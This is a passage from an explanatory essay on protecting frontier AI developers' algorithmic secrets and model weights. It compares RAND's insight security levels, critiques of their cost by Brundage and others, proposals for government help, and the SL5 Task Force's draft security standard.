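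The company also plants slightly altered recipes, so that a leaked version points to the person or group that had it. The altered settings could mislead researchers who tried to use them, so the company would have to keep them out of working copies. ISL4 also bans coding assistants that send code to an outside vendor. A frontier developer could run its own model inside the secure network, so the ban would be less of a burden for it than for most software companies.

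ISL5 adds few requirements, but they affect researchers' lives as well as their work. People with access to the most sensitive insights work in only one compartment, can't work from home, and may have to live on site. They also need government clearance or an equivalent. Different compartments buy equipment from different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't expose them all.

About 70% of the additions come at ISL3 and ISL4, where protecting insights starts to require much more than protecting weights. A company at WSL2 has 47 of RAND's weight measures, by the count given earlier, and ISL2 adds 22. A company at WSL4 has 94, and ISL4 adds 98. These figures are only a rough guide, since some measures overlap or cost far more than others, but they suggest that extending a weight security program to cover insights takes moderate extra work at level 2 and doubles the work at level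 4.

The measures also change in type. All four added at ISL1 concern technology, while eight of the ten added at ISL5 concern compartments, staff or buildings. A security department can do most of the early work by itself, but the later levels determine who the company hires and how it does research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some companies to choose different security levels for weights and algorithmic insights. For example, a company might pursue WSL4 but stay at ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. Its security would probably stop most operations by a capable state to steal the weights, but it would protect the algorithmic insights only against a lone professional with a few weeks and $10,000. The same state could therefore target a researcher to get the insights instead of trying to steal the weights.

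The reverse choice is harder because each insight level includes the weight level with the same number. On a strict reading, a company can't claim ISL4 without meeting WSL4. This requirement makes sense for OpenAI or Anthropic, where stolen weights would also reveal some of the insights, but less sense for a developer such as DeepSeek, which gives its weights away and might still want to keep its next training recipe secret.

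### One question at each level

RAND illustrates the levels with the hypothetical company whose training team has found an unusually efficient recipe. Dr. Chen, who works on data there, needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the data mix so that her team can decide which data to prioritize.

With no precautions, her question leads to the leak described earlier, in which a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel.

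At ISL1, the chat system is encrypted and keeps a record of the exchange, and the recipe stays in a central repository. But any employee who logs in can read the recipe, and an attacker with one stolen password can read it along with every other team's secrets.

At ISL2, Chen can't open the training team's repository. She asks her manager, who asks the training team's leader. The leader sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data, which answers her question without giving her the recipe. An attacker who takes over her account gets the summary and her own team's work. The protection depends on the leader's judgment, and a busy leader might find it easier to send the whole document.

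In an example at ISL3, the training compartment has the codeword ALPINE and the data compartment has the codeword SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE authorizes a request for information from SUMMIT, and a researcher in ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The company sends the summary through a logged channel, where monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who asked many compartments for information would leave a conspicuous record.

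At ISL4, two people in ALPINE have to approve the transfer. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen's copy, and the same copying restrictions apply to anything she writes from it. An attacker who controlled every server in SUMMIT would learn only what ALPINE had sent, because ALPINE uses different encryption keys. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim that the attacker would learn nothing about ALPINE, which is too strong because the summary is now in SUMMIT, encrypted with SUMMIT's keys.

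At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who may know that a request exists but may not see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary inside their secure building, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it on a storage device to a handoff point, and the company later wipes the device. An attacker would need a separate human or physical operation against each compartment.

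In this scenario, Chen has a single question that a short summary can answer, but real research usually produces more questions. If she needed ten rounds of clarification and each took one working day, she would wait two weeks for what she could have learned in an afternoon by reading the recipe. The ALPINE researchers might also leave out a detail that mattered to her because they don't know enough about her data.

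The summary could itself be valuable. For example, a statement that the recipe works well only with a large share of mathematical text might save a rival months of experiments. From ISL2 on, somebody has to decide how much of an insight a summary gives away, and a company can't leave that decision to its security staff because it requires technical judgment.

### What compartments can achieve

Compartments mainly limit how much a spy can steal. Suppose again that 200 people know a recipe and that each has a 1% chance of being a spy. If all 200 know everything, there is an 87% chance that at least one spy knows the whole recipe. If the company splits the recipe among four compartments of 50 people each, there is still an 87% chance of at least one spy, but only about a 2% chance that all four compartments have one.

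A state chooses its targets, so the real odds would be worse than if spies were placed at random. Executives and the people who coordinate the compartments may also know enough to reconstruct most of the recipe. Compartmentalization also works badly for a compact insight. If one compartment holds an idea as important as the transformer, a single spy there can steal it, and securing the other three does little to help.

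Protection therefore depends as much on how a company divides its insights into compartments as on how it secures each compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the divisions to each company but suggest options such as separating new architectures from data processing methods, or existing capabilities from plans for future research. They also admit that ISL5's rule of one compartment per person is particularly hard to apply in AI research, because researchers often have to combine insights from several areas.

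### How RAND set the levels

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and ten more contributed in writing. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature, and asked participants and people connected with the Frontier Model Forum to comment on a draft.

The participants answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether a company could prevent it, and RAND combined their answers into scores from 1 to 5. It then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to see where a level looked too weak or too strong. A high score therefore means that most experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it is easy or common.

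Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains only the material on compartments. So readers can't see how closely the experts agreed on a particular attack, or how much a measure's assigned level depends on a few votes.

The choice of experts is a bigger weakness. Of the 20 participants, RAND lists four under security engineering, four under security leadership, three under human intelligence and three under hardware security, but only one under AI research and one under AI safety. The group was well qualified to judge how a spy would attack a company, but less qualified to judge which insights matter most or how much slower a research team would work if its members couldn't read each other's code.

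The study also doesn't estimate what any insight is worth. In the scenario, the stolen recipe would save a rival hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, but that figure is hypothetical. RAND describes its framework as a way to find out what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker. The company must decide for itself which insights deserve that effort.

The higher levels would look pointless if a company judged insights one at a time. A shielded building can take years to plan and construct, while a typical secret may last only a few months before somebody else finds it. A company considering ISL4 therefore has to estimate the value of everything it will discover over the building's lifetime, which is much harder than valuing a single insight.

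RAND's and AI 2027's levels also measure different things, even though their numbers match. A company could adopt every ISL3 measure and still lose a kilobyte of important text to an OC3 attacker more than 5% of the time, and so miss SSL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who think frontier developers could probably start on ISL3 now, and Dean, who thought it unlikely that American companies would withstand an OC3 attempt on their secrets before 2027, could therefore both be right.

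### What secrecy costs inside a company

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden of each level but give no figures. They think ISL1 and ISL2 impose very little, and that many developers may already have taken most of the steps they require. At ISL3 the constraints become noticeable, though defense contractors already work under similar ones. They say ISL4 and ISL5 would require "a fundamentally different mode of operation".

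The experts mostly agreed on the lower levels and on the need for compartments and better personnel security. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential against states. Each group was probably drawing on the attacks it had seen.

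Supporters and skeptics of strict security generally agreed that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive. They disagreed most sharply about whether protecting the insights was worth the lost productivity. Nobody can settle that without estimating the value of the insights and the loss of research speed, and the study estimates neither.

Some of the burden falls on researchers. At ISL4, the company can search their bags when they leave a secure area, review their social media posts and require them to take vacations so that a colleague can spot irregularities in their work. Researchers who dislike this can join a competitor with looser rules, and they will take years of knowledge with them. Strict secrecy could therefore increase leaks through departing employees, which it is meant to prevent.

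Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes the economic case against trying to protect most secrets. He wrote his essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. A "security doomer" thinks that developers can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or can do so only by slowing research too much. Brundage thinks this view is too pessimistic about weights but largely right about algorithmic secrets.

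The main drawback, in this view, is lost time. Compartments mean that fewer people look at each problem, and delays matter because no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. Brundage argues that a company can't accept a security measure that slows it by, say, 50%, or annoys its researchers so much that they leave.

The size of the slowdown affects how long a company can keep its lead. Suppose a company is four months ahead, roughly the average gap Epoch AI found between closed and open-weight models. If compartments slow its research by half while its rivals keep their pace, the rivals gain six months on it each year, and its lead disappears in eight months. With a slowdown of a third, the lead lasts one year. With a slowdown of 10%, the company loses about five weeks a year and stays ahead for more than three years.

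This leaves out what the company gains from secrecy. If rivals were stealing its insights and closing the gap by two months a year, stopping the theft would be worth a 10% slowdown but far from worth a 50% one. Companies could estimate the slowdown by trying strict rules on one team first, which would be more informative than another round of expert ratings.

Brundage also doubts that security clearances, the traditional tool for protecting state secrets, would work. Frontier AI companies in the US depend on many researchers who aren't citizens, so requiring everyone to hold a clearance would exclude people they can't easily replace. RAND's description of ISL5 includes such a rule, with "cleared U.S. persons" as its example, but only for specific insights. A company would lose fewer researchers by applying the rule to fewer insights.

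### Government help

Companies can buy locks and soundproofing themselves, but they can't run government background investigations or see intelligence files on the people they hire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies might need the government for some measures at ISL4 and ISL5. They advise any company that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start preparing its buildings, staff vetting and supply chain now. In polls Dean cites, security professionals also broadly agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5, the highest level in RAND's original naming.

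In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to reach that level and protect American AI from theft, tampering and sabotage. The program would cover hardware, software, personnel and facilities, and could spread costs that no single company wants to bear. Brundage favors the same approach for weights, with public money for research on secure chips and for software that any developer can use.

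But government help would come with conditions. A clearance system gives officials a say in whom a private company may employ, and the rules might be hard to reverse once the company had built its research around them.

### Weights first and secrets soon after

Brundage proposes concentrating on weights. Like RAND, he points out that few people need direct access to the weight file, whereas a secret is easy to remember and pass on. He adds that a secret is only valuable when somebody with enough chips uses it to make better weights or run them more effectively. That requirement offers little protection if the thief is a state-backed developer with plenty of chips. He accepts that some secrets deserve protection for a while but would not build a major industry-wide program around them.

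One way to reconcile the two positions is to secure the weights first and the secrets soon afterwards. The weights would come first because some future model may be able to do much of the work of AI research. Its weights would be worth more than any one insight, as Aschenbrenner also thought, and a thief could use them at once, so a company would need strong protection for them by the time the model existed.

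Algorithmic secrets would also quickly become more valuable if AI sped up research. If better algorithms make compute three times as effective each year, one month's insights make it about 1.1 times as effective. If AI made that progress ten times as fast, one month would produce as many insights as ten months do today, making compute about 2.5 times as effective. The increase would be smaller if the AI only replaced human labor and a shortage of compute for experiments still held research back.

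Secrecy might also become easier at the same point. Dean expected that once AI did most of the research, a company could cut the number of people with access. A hundred well-paid people in a secure building would be far easier to manage than 2,000 in ordinary offices, and fewer researchers would have to live with the restrictions. This supports waiting before imposing ISL5 on everybody.

Waiting too long is dangerous, however, because a company can't build a shielded facility or a vetting system in a few weeks. Insights that leak before the change also can't be made secret again, including those that made the research model possible. For that reason, Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion about timing and wanted strong protection for secrets years before weights. A reasonable compromise is to adopt ISL2 and much of ISL3 now, since the burden is modest, and to start on the slow parts of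 ISL4 without yet making everybody work under its rules.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart helped to found, uses a single standard for weights and insights rather than separate levels. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft, which covers a company's critical assets. These include models above a capability threshold and any research or software that could help an adversary develop comparable ones. The standard also covers the data that goes into the models, which an attacker might poison, and their outputs, which a rival might use for distillation.

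The SL5 Task Force mainly aims to protect a company that is close to fully automating AI research. It wants developers to have the option of reaching security level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of that level, and on the present path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

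In the draft, all model development takes place on a network with no outside connections. This network contains smaller "weight enclaves" for systems that handle weights directly. The enclaves strictly limit which programs can run and how fast data can leave. AI models run experiments on the wider network, outside the enclaves. The isolation therefore helps protect algorithmic insights, but the limit on outgoing data does not cover them and would do little to protect them anyway.

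The Task Force also grades sensitivity on a five-step scale, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The draft assigns these grades to people based on their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. It doesn't grade individual documents or datasets. At SenL-1, an employee goes through basic checks and signs a standard confidentiality agreement. At the highest levels, the company interviews the employee and their references, intensively monitors the employee's work, and restricts what the employee may do after leaving.

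Grading people by their access to models could miss a researcher who knows a recipe but never touches the weights, as Anthropic's 2025 definition of insiders did. The draft partly avoids this because everyone who uses the isolated network must work in a secure area, and only people at SenL-5 may enter one without an escort. In practice, most researchers on frontier models would therefore need the highest level of vetting, at considerable expense, whether or not they handled weights.

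The rules for buildings leave companies more choice. Thiergart and colleagues base them on the US standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence, but a company would adopt only the parts that address its concerns. A company worried mainly about theft of weights and encryption keys could follow different rules from one that also wants to protect algorithmic secrets. Two companies might therefore both claim level 5 but protect their algorithmic secrets quite differently.

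Thiergart and colleagues call their personnel scheme the strongest practical substitute for government clearance available to a private company. But they list as an open question whether it would be enough against the most capable states, or whether companies would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

No AI developer is publicly known to have adopted RAND's insight levels or AI 2027's secrets levels. The Task Force has closer links to the industry. In its draft, it thanks security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but notes that their contributions don't imply endorsement. According to a profile of Thiergart from MATS, an AI safety research program, her team is building mock level 5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs. The profile doesn't name the labs, and none of them has to use the design.
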